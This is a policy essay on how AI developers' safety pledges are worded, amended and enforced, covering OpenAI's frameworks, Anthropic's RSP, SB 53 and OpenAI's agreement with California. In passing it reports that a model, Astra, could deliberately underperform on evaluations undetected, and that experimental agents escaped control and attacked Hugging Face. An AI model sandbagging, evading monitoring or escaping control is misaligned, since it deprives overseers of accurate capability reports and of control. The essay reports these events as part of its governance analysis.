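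Whether OpenAI kept its pledge depends on when its duty to halt development began. If it began on 7 August, OpenAI should have halted all development of Astra until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but it halted only part. OpenAI could answer that the duty began when it found that the model was Critical, and by then it had the safeguards. The framework requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and OpenAI added some. But the framework has no rule on whether to halt development when a model might be Critical, so an outsider can't prove a breach.

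Not For Private Gain's narrower criticism, that OpenAI was improvising safeguards at the moment it needed them, is harder to answer. Still, the clause seems to have had some effect. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing development as the framework required. A developer with only a vague promise could have carried on without telling anyone.

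OpenAI has been slower to update its written framework. In August it said it would "evolve" the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". By early December it appeared not to have published any version later than April 2025. The written rule therefore still requires OpenAI to halt until it specifies Critical safeguards, even though it released a Critical model three months earlier.

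In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain noted that breaking this one can bring penalties under SB 53, but that it leaves out the promise to stop development at the Critical level.

### Rewriting the Charter clause

With all seven parts, the Charter's promise might look like this. The figures are invented.

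1. This clause applies if another developer has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and a higher chance than OpenAI. AGI means a system that matches experienced workers on more than half of paid tasks, weighted by wages. The other developer must let outside evaluators test its models and must have promised to pause if they find its safeguards inadequate.
2. To estimate the two chances, a panel will use each developer's results on 500 work tasks, which it will replace every year, and each developer's training plans.
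3. The panel will have five members with no financial interest in either developer, and will decide by majority vote.
4. It will report every six months, and within 30 days if an OpenAI director asks.
5. If the panel lacks the evidence to decide, OpenAI will start no training run larger than its last one until the panel reaches a decision.
6. Within 30 days of a finding that the clause applies, OpenAI will stop training more capable models and offer the other developer a fifth of its computing power for safety work.
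7. These duties end when two reports in a row find that the clause no longer applies.

A journalist could find out whether OpenAI had kept this promise, but it would still be a bad promise in several ways. The rival has no duty to show the panel anything, so under the fifth term it could freeze OpenAI's training by staying silent. If training could continue by default instead, OpenAI could escape the promise by withholding its own plans.

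The trigger also works poorly in close races. If the panel puts the rival's chance at 55% and OpenAI's at 54%, the future of a very large company depends on a one-point difference that no forecaster could defend. Requiring a ten-point lead would fix that but exempt close races, and OpenAI wrote the original clause because it feared a race that left no time for safety. OpenAI could also escape the duty by speeding up until its own chance was higher. The 2018 wording also allows this, since it covers only a project that gets close to AGI "before we do".

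A reckless rival might satisfy the safety conditions on paper, and an agreement by one leading company to stop competing with another might break antitrust law. A more exact clause also raises only q. The gain from breaking the promise would be greatest just as AGI came within reach, and the panel would make little difference if OpenAI's board could easily delete the clause.

The promise to stop is easier to fix than the promise to assist. OpenAI could tie it to the abilities of its own models, which it can measure, rather than to a forecast of a rival's progress. But the promise would then be an ordinary if-then commitment and would no longer oblige OpenAI to give way to anyone.

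### When tests go stale

Critics of exact triggers object that tests become less informative over time and that developers learn to game them. Astra illustrates the first problem. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model may have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did well again, and used two previously unknown flaws. A perfect score on the old test would not have distinguished Astra from a far more dangerous model, or from one that had memorized the answers.

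A developer that wants a low score can give the model poor prompts or few tools. OpenAI's framework guards against this by treating any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The model may also hide its ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reported that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

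A pledge could use a range of scores instead of a single pass mark. A score below 30% might clear the model, a score above 70% might trigger the safeguards, and outside experts would have 30 days to investigate anything in between. The pledge could also retire a test once models score near the top, and treat the trigger as met until the developer names a harder test. Using a range will cause false alarms, because some harmless models will score in the middle.

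Independent judgment is more adaptable than any test. OpenAI's case that Astra was Critical relied partly on expert-led assessments, in which the model built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file. But outsiders will struggle to prove that an expert judgment was wrong. They can check whether the right people made the decision on time and published their reasons, but this check is of little use if those people work for the developer.

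The most useful reply is a duty to act whenever the developer can't rule out danger. Astra was in that state for more than three weeks, and OpenAI took some precautions during that time. But the duty needs a limit. Karnofsky thought developers could probably never rule out a dangerous capability completely, so a literal version would stop all development. A workable clause might require the developer to convince a named decision-maker, by a set date, that the chance of the capability is below 5%.

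OpenAI has moved partway toward this. In its September post, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, although OpenAI called that standard "aspirational".

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but the proposal leaves the exact threshold open. One suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text and would not top out at 100% as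 ExploitBench did. But perplexity measures general ability, so a threshold based on it could hold back a harmless model and miss a weaker one with a dangerous specialty.

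## Rules for changing a pledge and public records of each change

A developer can rewrite even a precisely worded pledge before having to act on it, unless the penalty for changing it openly is high enough to deter this. For most safety frameworks, the penalty is some bad press. Founders can increase it by writing rules for how the pledge may change.

### Slowing a change down

A notice period requires the developer to publish a proposed change some weeks before it takes effect. Employees can then object or threaten to leave, and customers and regulators can ask questions, while the old rule still applies. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California, for example, requires 21 days' notice of certain changes. A duty to give reasons for a change lets readers compare those reasons with the developer's later conduct. If a developer drops a safety test as unreliable, it will look bad if it boasts about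 the same test when it launches its next model.

Version archives and marked-up comparisons make changes to a pledge easier to find, though they do not delay the changes. A marked-up comparison, which lawyers call a redline, strikes out deleted words and underlines new ones. Without one, a reader could spend an afternoon comparing two long documents to find one missing sentence.

Requiring a developer to get consent for a change is a stronger check than requiring it to publish the change. The consent could come from a body whose members gain nothing from the release that the rule is holding up. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, is a candidate. But under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board approves changes "in consultation with" the trust, so the trust can't block one. Since April 2026, though, Anthropic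 has needed the trust's approval when it chooses outside reviewers for its risk reports.

Delayed effect works by shrinking the gain from amending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could release a model four months ahead of its rivals, that each month of the lead is worth $100 million, and that weakening the safety rule in its way would cost $50 million in reputation. If the change takes effect at once, the developer gains $400 million for $50 million. If it takes effect after d months, the gain in millions falls to 100 × (4 − d), and amending stops being worthwhile when

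100 × (4 − d) < 50

which means a delay of more than three and a half months. A is still $50 million. Delay works well when the prize is being first. It does little against a permanent burden, such as a ban on a profitable product, because the developer can simply wait.

These devices also slow down improvements, but a developer that discovers a new danger should be able to add a safeguard the same day. Founders could let the company strengthen protections immediately and weaken them only after notice, delay and outside consent. However, it can be hard to tell whether a change strengthens or weakens a protection. In 2024, for example, Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous capability. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests can miss new risks, but the change also left the company judging its own argument. One workable rule is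 to treat any deletion or loosened numerical requirement as a weakening unless the disinterested body certifies otherwise. Even so, a company that can't easily withdraw a safeguard may hesitate to promise it, so experimental promises might need an expiry date.

Existing rules use few of these devices. The table compares the RSP with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote for regulators, and with the minimum that California's SB 53 requires.

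| | Anthropic's RSP | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | SB 53 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the public learns of a change | By the day it takes effect | Within 30 days afterwards, if material | Within 30 days afterwards, if material |
| Reasons | No duty, but Anthropic must record the differences | Yes, for material changes | Yes, for material changes |
| Who approves | The board, after consulting the trust | OpenAI's lawyers run the process, and a nonprofit board committee reviews material changes | The company alone |
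| Slower route for weakening | None | None | None |

### Reading Anthropic's changelog

The RSP ends with a changelog covering nine versions from September 2023 to July 2026. Until 2026, a patient reader could learn from it much of what Anthropic had removed. The entry for version 2.0, from October 2024, records that Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin in its testing, and stopped promising to protect its less dangerous models against distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers. Anthropic introduced these changes as "a more flexible and nuanced approach", so readers have to work out which ones weakened its commitments.

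On a separate page of updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late under the old three-month rule, and explained that the longer interval would prevent rushed testing. That explanation is plausible, and few companies volunteer such lapses. But the change also shows how easily a developer can respond to a missed deadline by extending it.

Anthropic's changelog and update page don't always match. In version 2.1, from March 2025, the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. The changelog mentions this under the heading "Iterative Commitment". The update page describes the version as "minor updates" and lists only the more general promise that replaced the old one.

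Two months later, version 2.2 excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from a security standard. Eight days after that, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. The entry for the change is clear, and Anthropic published a redline, but no rule required the company to wait. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists among the policy's failings that "the requirements got changed somewhat when inconvenient."

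Anthropic's changelog is least informative about the largest change. In the 2024 entry, Anthropic wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, ended that unconditional promise because Anthropic no longer wanted to keep it if its rivals carried on. The entry for version 3.0 has two sentences. The first describes the update as "a comprehensive rewrite", and the second links to Anthropic's announcement (2026). In the next entry, Anthropic notes that it may consider pausing even where its remaining commitments don't require it. A careful reader might infer that pausing had become mostly optional, but the changelog alone doesn't show that Anthropic had withdrawn the promise.

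Anthropic is much franker in the policy's introduction, where it explains that the old version committed it to reducing its own risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, and that it can't follow its new industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. A reader who opens the whole document will find the change. In late May 2026 the archive had redlines for four small revisions but none for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Because a redline of a complete rewrite would mark nearly all the text as changed, a list of every old promise, each followed by its replacement or the word "removed", would have been more useful.

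In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite, an Anthropic employee points out that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means A was low from the beginning.

### Outside trackers

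Companies have little reason to publicize cuts to their own pledges, so outsiders keep records too. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, runs a Seoul Tracker, which records whether companies kept their promise at the 2024 summit to adopt safety frameworks. It also compiles the OpenAI Files, a collection of reports and insider accounts about OpenAI's governance. Another site, *OpenAI Report Card*, grades OpenAI on its agreement with California. It found that, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation had appointed a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. This duty was easy to grade because the agreement specified how many such directors were required and by what date.

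Trackers can compare published texts, but they can't see whether a company ran a test that it never reported. They are also small and vulnerable to legal pressure. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, describing how someone came to his door in Oklahoma with a legal demand for every text, email and document relating to OpenAI's governance and investors. A large company can afford such a dispute far more easily than a watchdog can.

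### California's SB 53

SB 53 gives trackers an official to complain to. It took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

These large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) lists some of the topics the framework must address, including the security of unreleased model weights and the danger that a model used inside the company will get around its overseers. The developer must review the framework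 at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Smaller frontier developers must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life.

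The law bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Both bans exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

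SB 53 therefore modestly raises the expected penalty for a breach, qL, and barely changes A. A developer can weaken its framework and publish the reason the following month. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Johnston's summary of the law's few requirements, which are to adopt a plan of your choice and communicate honestly, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it."

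### New York, Europe and Washington

New York's RAISE Act follows the same model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and as of early December 2026 it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator.

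The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is formally voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the binding AI Act. The Code is stricter than SB 53 about changes. A signatory must keep a changelog explaining how and why it updated its framework, and must send regulators the unredacted text within five business days of confirming an update. Every signatory with a top-tier model must also assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The European Commission was due to gain the power in August 2026 to fine developers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

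A federal law could override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", which would write state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE into a federal framework. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the proposal appeared in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill in Congress. No federal statute appears to have displaced the state laws by early December 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53 published in November, notes that the law had already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

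### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI describes the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as meeting "baseline legal requirements", while the older Preparedness Framework covers situations where OpenAI's practices go further. Not For Private Gain called the new document "watered-down" and identified several duties that OpenAI had left out or softened.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
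|---|---|---|
| Highest capability level | Halt development until OpenAI specifies safeguards | Don't deploy until the risk is acceptable; no express duty to halt development |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges thresholds and safeguards | Makes recommendations |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases, for risks from evading oversight |
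| Risks | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control |

The new framework requires less of OpenAI but covers a wider range of risks. The gap on internal models matters a great deal, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on experimental models that OpenAI hadn't released. That incident was a borderline case under the document that SB 53 enforces.

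Anthropic also describes the RSP as voluntary and says it addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. SB 53's duty to justify material changes within 30 days therefore doesn't automatically apply to the RSP, the better-known document.

### The Midas Project's complaints

In February 2026, the Midas Project first accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, after the company released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. That rating called for safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

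OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said the model had not shown such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had only proxy tests and no definitive measure. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, responded that the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

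Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company published the clarification alongside the model it exempted. An amendment rule with a notice period would have forced OpenAI to settle the pledge's meaning before releasing the model. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

The second complaint came in September and concerned the new framework. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's safety reports for GPT-5.6 Preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra did not assign the models any of the framework's numbered risk tiers. OpenAI had instead assessed them under the Preparedness Framework, which has no loss-of-control category. The company said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

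The text gives OpenAI some support, since it promised to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and never defined any for manipulation. But OpenAI also promised to document the results of its risk assessments in the transparency reports that SB 53 requires. The omission hardly matters for cyberattacks, because the top tier closely matches the Critical rating that OpenAI did publish for Astra. Readers had good reason to want a rating for loss of control, though, because its second tier includes models that can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, and OpenAI's own testers had found that Astra could underperform on purpose without being caught.

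California has acted against OpenAI, though apparently over neither complaint. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, served a subpoena at the end of September, and sued on 16 November. When it served the subpoena, his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

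The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because unfair-competition claims can rest on violations of other laws. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. Deception claims of this kind predate any AI statute. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

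### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

A law that holds companies to whatever they write gives their lawyers a reason to write less. Before SB 53, a company could earn goodwill by putting an ambitious promise in its safety framework, and it faced few consequences for breaking it. Now the company risks a penalty if it breaks that promise, but it usually risks nothing by leaving the promise out, because the law lets the company decide most of the framework's content.

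OpenAI's behavior fits this account but doesn't prove it. Three months after the Midas Project tried to hold it to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI designated a different document for SB 53, and that document has no equivalent of the disputed safeguard clause. But the approach of European enforcement could also explain the timing, and OpenAI has kept the older framework in place. In August it also asked California to require monitoring of models during development, though it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might improve safety and also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

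Making fewer promises is a loss only if the company would have kept the others. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't follow, but warns that other developers may use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. It becomes a problem when a company shows the public a broad document and the regulator a narrow one. SB 53's ban on misleading statements could discourage this if the attorney general applies it to statements in companies' voluntary frameworks.

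If the law set a minimum for the pledge, the developer could not amend that part on its own. It could still drop its own additions, but to remove the legal minimum it would have to persuade a legislature or regulator, which is slower and more public than a board vote.

A legal requirement led OpenAI to address manipulation again, but without much of a commitment. The company dropped the subject from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, then included it in the document it wrote for the EU Code, which requires it. OpenAI described its approach there as "exploratory" and suggested that monitoring after release might suit the risk better than testing before it.

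A stronger minimum would require specific acts, such as publishing a rating for every listed risk before release, naming the person who decides, and applying the same rules to models that developers use only internally. Tests go out of date too quickly to be written into a statute, so a regulator could update them. Ziosi and colleagues include the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. They describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules, which makes sense while nobody is sure what the right safeguards are. But a state can't learn much about loss of control from reports that don't rate that risk.

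## Giving outsiders the right to enforce

Founders who want a firmer promise than SB 53 requires can give someone outside the company the right to take it to court.

### Who can sue over a broken promise

The most obvious outsider to hold this right is the other party to a contract. If a developer promises a cloud provider that outside testers will examine every model before release, the provider can sue when the developer releases one without that testing. But the provider may prefer to keep a large customer happy, and it would have to pay for a lawsuit that mostly benefits other people.

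The two parties can also give a third party the right to sue. Courts look for evidence that the parties intended this, since many contracts benefit people without giving them any rights. In *Martinez v Socoma Companies* (1974), several firms had taken federal money in return for promising to train and hire unemployed residents of East Los Angeles. The firms didn't provide the jobs, and residents sued. The California Supreme Court ruled against the residents because the government had wanted to help the area without giving each of them a claim to damages. A lawsuit by an outsider under a contract "for the benefit of humanity" would probably fail for the same reason. A particular safety institute would have a much better chance if the contract named it and stated that it could sue.

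Donors to a charity usually can't enforce the terms of their gifts unless they reserved the right to do so. A foundation gave the University of Bridgeport up to $250,000 for scholarships in medical fields, and the university later closed its nursing school. In 1997 Connecticut's Supreme Court ruled that the foundation couldn't sue because it hadn't reserved the right to.

State attorneys general are responsible for policing charities because the beneficiaries are often too numerous and too loosely defined to do it themselves. In Delaware, the attorney general represents them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

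Although everyone alive has an interest in OpenAI's mission, almost nobody can sue over it. Courts generally want plaintiffs to show an injury of their own, but a higher risk of catastrophe affects everybody alike. Judges also worry that if any beneficiary could sue, charities would spend their money on lawyers and might face contradictory orders. These are good reasons to limit lawsuits, but the limits leave the public dependent on one official's willingness to act.

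At a public benefit corporation (PBC), shareholders above Delaware's ownership threshold can sue over the balancing duty, but the public benefit may reduce their profits. The letter Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out in May 2025 that no shareholder had enforced a PBC's mission in any reported case since Delaware passed its PBC law more than a decade earlier. Even a willing shareholder would have a hard case to prove, because Delaware law protects a balancing decision by informed and disinterested directors unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

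According to the same letter, this mattered for OpenAI because the nonprofit completely managed the business, which was then a limited liability company whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. An attorney general who supervised the nonprofit therefore had authority over the business too. Converting the business into an ordinary PBC would have ended that authority, because attorneys general have no direct authority over a PBC board that chooses profit over purpose, unless it commits a crime.

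### The California agreement

OpenAI needed the consent of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to restructure, and he used this to rebuild part of the link. On 27 October 2025, his office and OpenAI's nonprofit signed a memorandum of understanding (California Attorney General, 2025). Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI accepted conditions in return. The table covers those that matter most for enforcement.

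| Subject | What the agreement requires | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | The PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' profits, on safety and security issues | No definition of a safety or security issue |
| Safety and Security Committee | This committee of the nonprofit's board has an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions, and can halt a release | The contract that creates the approval right isn't public |
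| Committee chair | The chair stays off the PBC board but can attend its meetings and receives its safety information | Other committee members may sit on both boards |
| Support | The PBC gives the nonprofit the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge | The nonprofit's board settles disputes, but most of its members also run the PBC |
| Public report | The PBC reports at least once a year on progress toward its mission | No exact date and no list of contents |
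| Notice | The nonprofit gives the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes | The attorney general gets time to respond, but no veto |
| Disputes | The Superior Court in San Francisco decides them | No fixed penalty |
| Ending the agreement | Both parties must consent in writing | They need no judge's approval and have no duty to tell the public |

Suppose OpenAI could release a model now or test it for another month. The directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the lost sales against the benefit of more testing, but OpenAI's directors must ignore the sales. If they still want to release the model, the Safety and Security Committee can stop them, even if the model passes every threshold in OpenAI's own framework. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), if the committee lets a dangerous model through for commercial reasons,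 the attorney general can intervene because the nonprofit's directors have breached their duty to the mission.

The rule doesn't extend to other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. The committee's exact powers are also unclear, because they come partly from an unpublished board resolution of September 2024. The committee oversees safety practices in development and deployment, but the agreement expressly mentions halting releases, not development. A power to halt releases would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which involved unreleased models.

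The notice rule covers a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's special voting rights and a move out of California. A notice that omits material facts doesn't count as filed, so OpenAI can't use one to start the 21 days. The attorney general can also hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. Still, three weeks is very short. The original investigation took a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

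Requiring the attorney general's consent to end the agreement raises the cost of amending it, A, well above that of a board vote. The expected penalty for a breach is much less certain. If OpenAI broke a term, the attorney general would have to ask a judge for a remedy. The nonprofit is also the only OpenAI entity formally party to the agreement, although many of the duties fall on the PBC. Damages against the nonprofit would come out of charitable money, so the public, which the agreement is meant to protect, would in effect pay for the breach.

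Another weakness is that neither state required the PBC's certificate of incorporation to include the Charter's promise to stop competing and start assisting. Not For Private Gain considers that step necessary to bind the company legally. California's text requires the PBC to "publish" the Charter and describes it as the principles the PBC will use. Delaware's summary is firmer because it lists the use of those principles among OpenAI's commitments.

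Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection the day after California's agreement. She had begun her own review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. Her conditions largely match California's, including the mission-only rule, the committee's power to halt releases, and advance notice of significant governance changes. Two officials therefore watch OpenAI, and one can still act if the other loses interest.

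### The first year

When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence emerged in May 2026, when Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that the company had not resisted.

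OpenAI's committee slowed some releases, which counts against the strongest versions of the claim that profit always wins. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compared the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three resolve tensions "in favor of financial interest". But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. OpenAI's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that cost little.

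In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's record on twenty commitments. It rated five as met and eight as presumably met, because it had no public evidence of a problem. It judged three potentially breached, one partly met and one uncertain, and the other two weren't due yet. So a group of lawyers and advocates who had followed the restructuring closely could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments.

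One potential breach concerned the mission-only rule. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to the evaluation that later led to the Hugging Face attack, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. These look like bad safety decisions, but the rule governs the reasons directors may consider. To prove a breach, someone would have to show that the directors knew about the tests and let money influence their decisions. Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether even the committee had known about the earlier escapes.

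The second potential breach was a lack of support for the nonprofit. The nonprofit had hired people to give away money, but it had no chief executive and no publicly known staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The committee's members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description leaves out the nonprofit's most important power, which is to oversee the PBC.

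The third was the independence of the PBC's directors. At the time of the review, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the PBC board, and six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that buy OpenAI's products. The agreement lets the PBC board decide for itself whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

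The nonprofit that guards the promise also has a financial reason to favor speed. Its warrant gives it more shares if the PBC's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warned that this might bias the committee's decisions about releases.

OpenAI met the deadline for appointing a second nonprofit-only director on 9 September, when it chose Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment research at OpenAI and then worked on model evaluation for the US government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but according to the OpenAI Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's. *OpenAI Report Card* objected that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still served on both boards. Christiano's expertise may matter more than this count suggests, since he also joined the Safety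 and Security Committee, which can halt a release without the PBC's agreement.

The first mission report appears to be late. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, and OpenAI had apparently not published a report by early December 2026. The agreement requires reports "at least annually" but sets no date for the first one, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the calendar year. A similar clause could prevent this argument by specifying a date.

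### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, tried to enforce its original promises without waiting for an attorney general. In 2024 he sued OpenAI in federal court, arguing that it had betrayed its charitable mission. A jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May 2026, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the case ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had broken any promise. Even if Musk won an appeal over the time limit, the trial court would still have to decide that question.

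Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a company abandons a promise gradually. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, took billions of dollars from Microsoft over the following years, and removed its profit caps in 2025. A plaintiff who sues at the first step may be unable to show much harm, but by the time the harm is obvious, the deadline for suing may have passed.

Musk was also an awkward guardian of the mission, because he owned a competing AI company. But his lawsuit produced information that nobody else had obtained. Kolter and Taylor testified at the trial, and the parties had to hand over internal documents. *OpenAI Report Card* used this material to describe OpenAI's dealings with companies in which its leaders held personal stakes. One was a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the California agreement. So even a failed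 lawsuit can make later breaches easier to detect.

### Writing a right that someone will use

A promise needs a named enforcer, and preferably a backup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a breach comes to light, a 40% chance that the attorney general then sues, and a 50% chance that the suit succeeds. The detection probability is

q = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

If losing would cost the developer $5 billion, its expected penalty is $500 million. Adding a second enforcer who is also 40% likely to sue and decides independently raises the chance that at least one sues to 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. That brings q to 16% and the expected penalty to $800 million. The real gain from having both California and Delaware is probably smaller, because their attorneys general worked together on the restructuring and may reach the same decisions.

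A better backup would be an enforcer with different incentives. For example, founders could give a safety nonprofit the right to sue if the attorney general hasn't acted within 90 days of a written complaint. California's attorney general can already authorize a private person, known as a relator, to sue over a charity's misconduct, but keeps control of the case. A contractual right to sue would be more useful when the attorney general doesn't want a case brought.

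The enforcer also has to find out about breaches. California's agreement provides for quarterly meetings with senior PBC staff and twice-yearly meetings with members of the nonprofit's board. These are useful, but OpenAI helps set the agenda and supplies the information. A stronger clause would give the enforcer every safety committee decision, and the evidence behind it, within a week. It would also let the enforcer demand documents and question staff, and require the company to publish the contract that defines the committee's powers, with redactions for security, so that outsiders could tell when the committee had failed to use those powers.

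Investigations cost money. Under the California agreement, the nonprofit pays for outside experts only when they review the major changes that need 21 days' notice, so it doesn't have to pay for an investigation into whether a safety test was adequate. The PBC could instead pay a fixed sum every year into an account that the enforcer controls. The PBC would owe this money whether or not there was a dispute, so investigating wouldn't put the enforcer's budget at risk.

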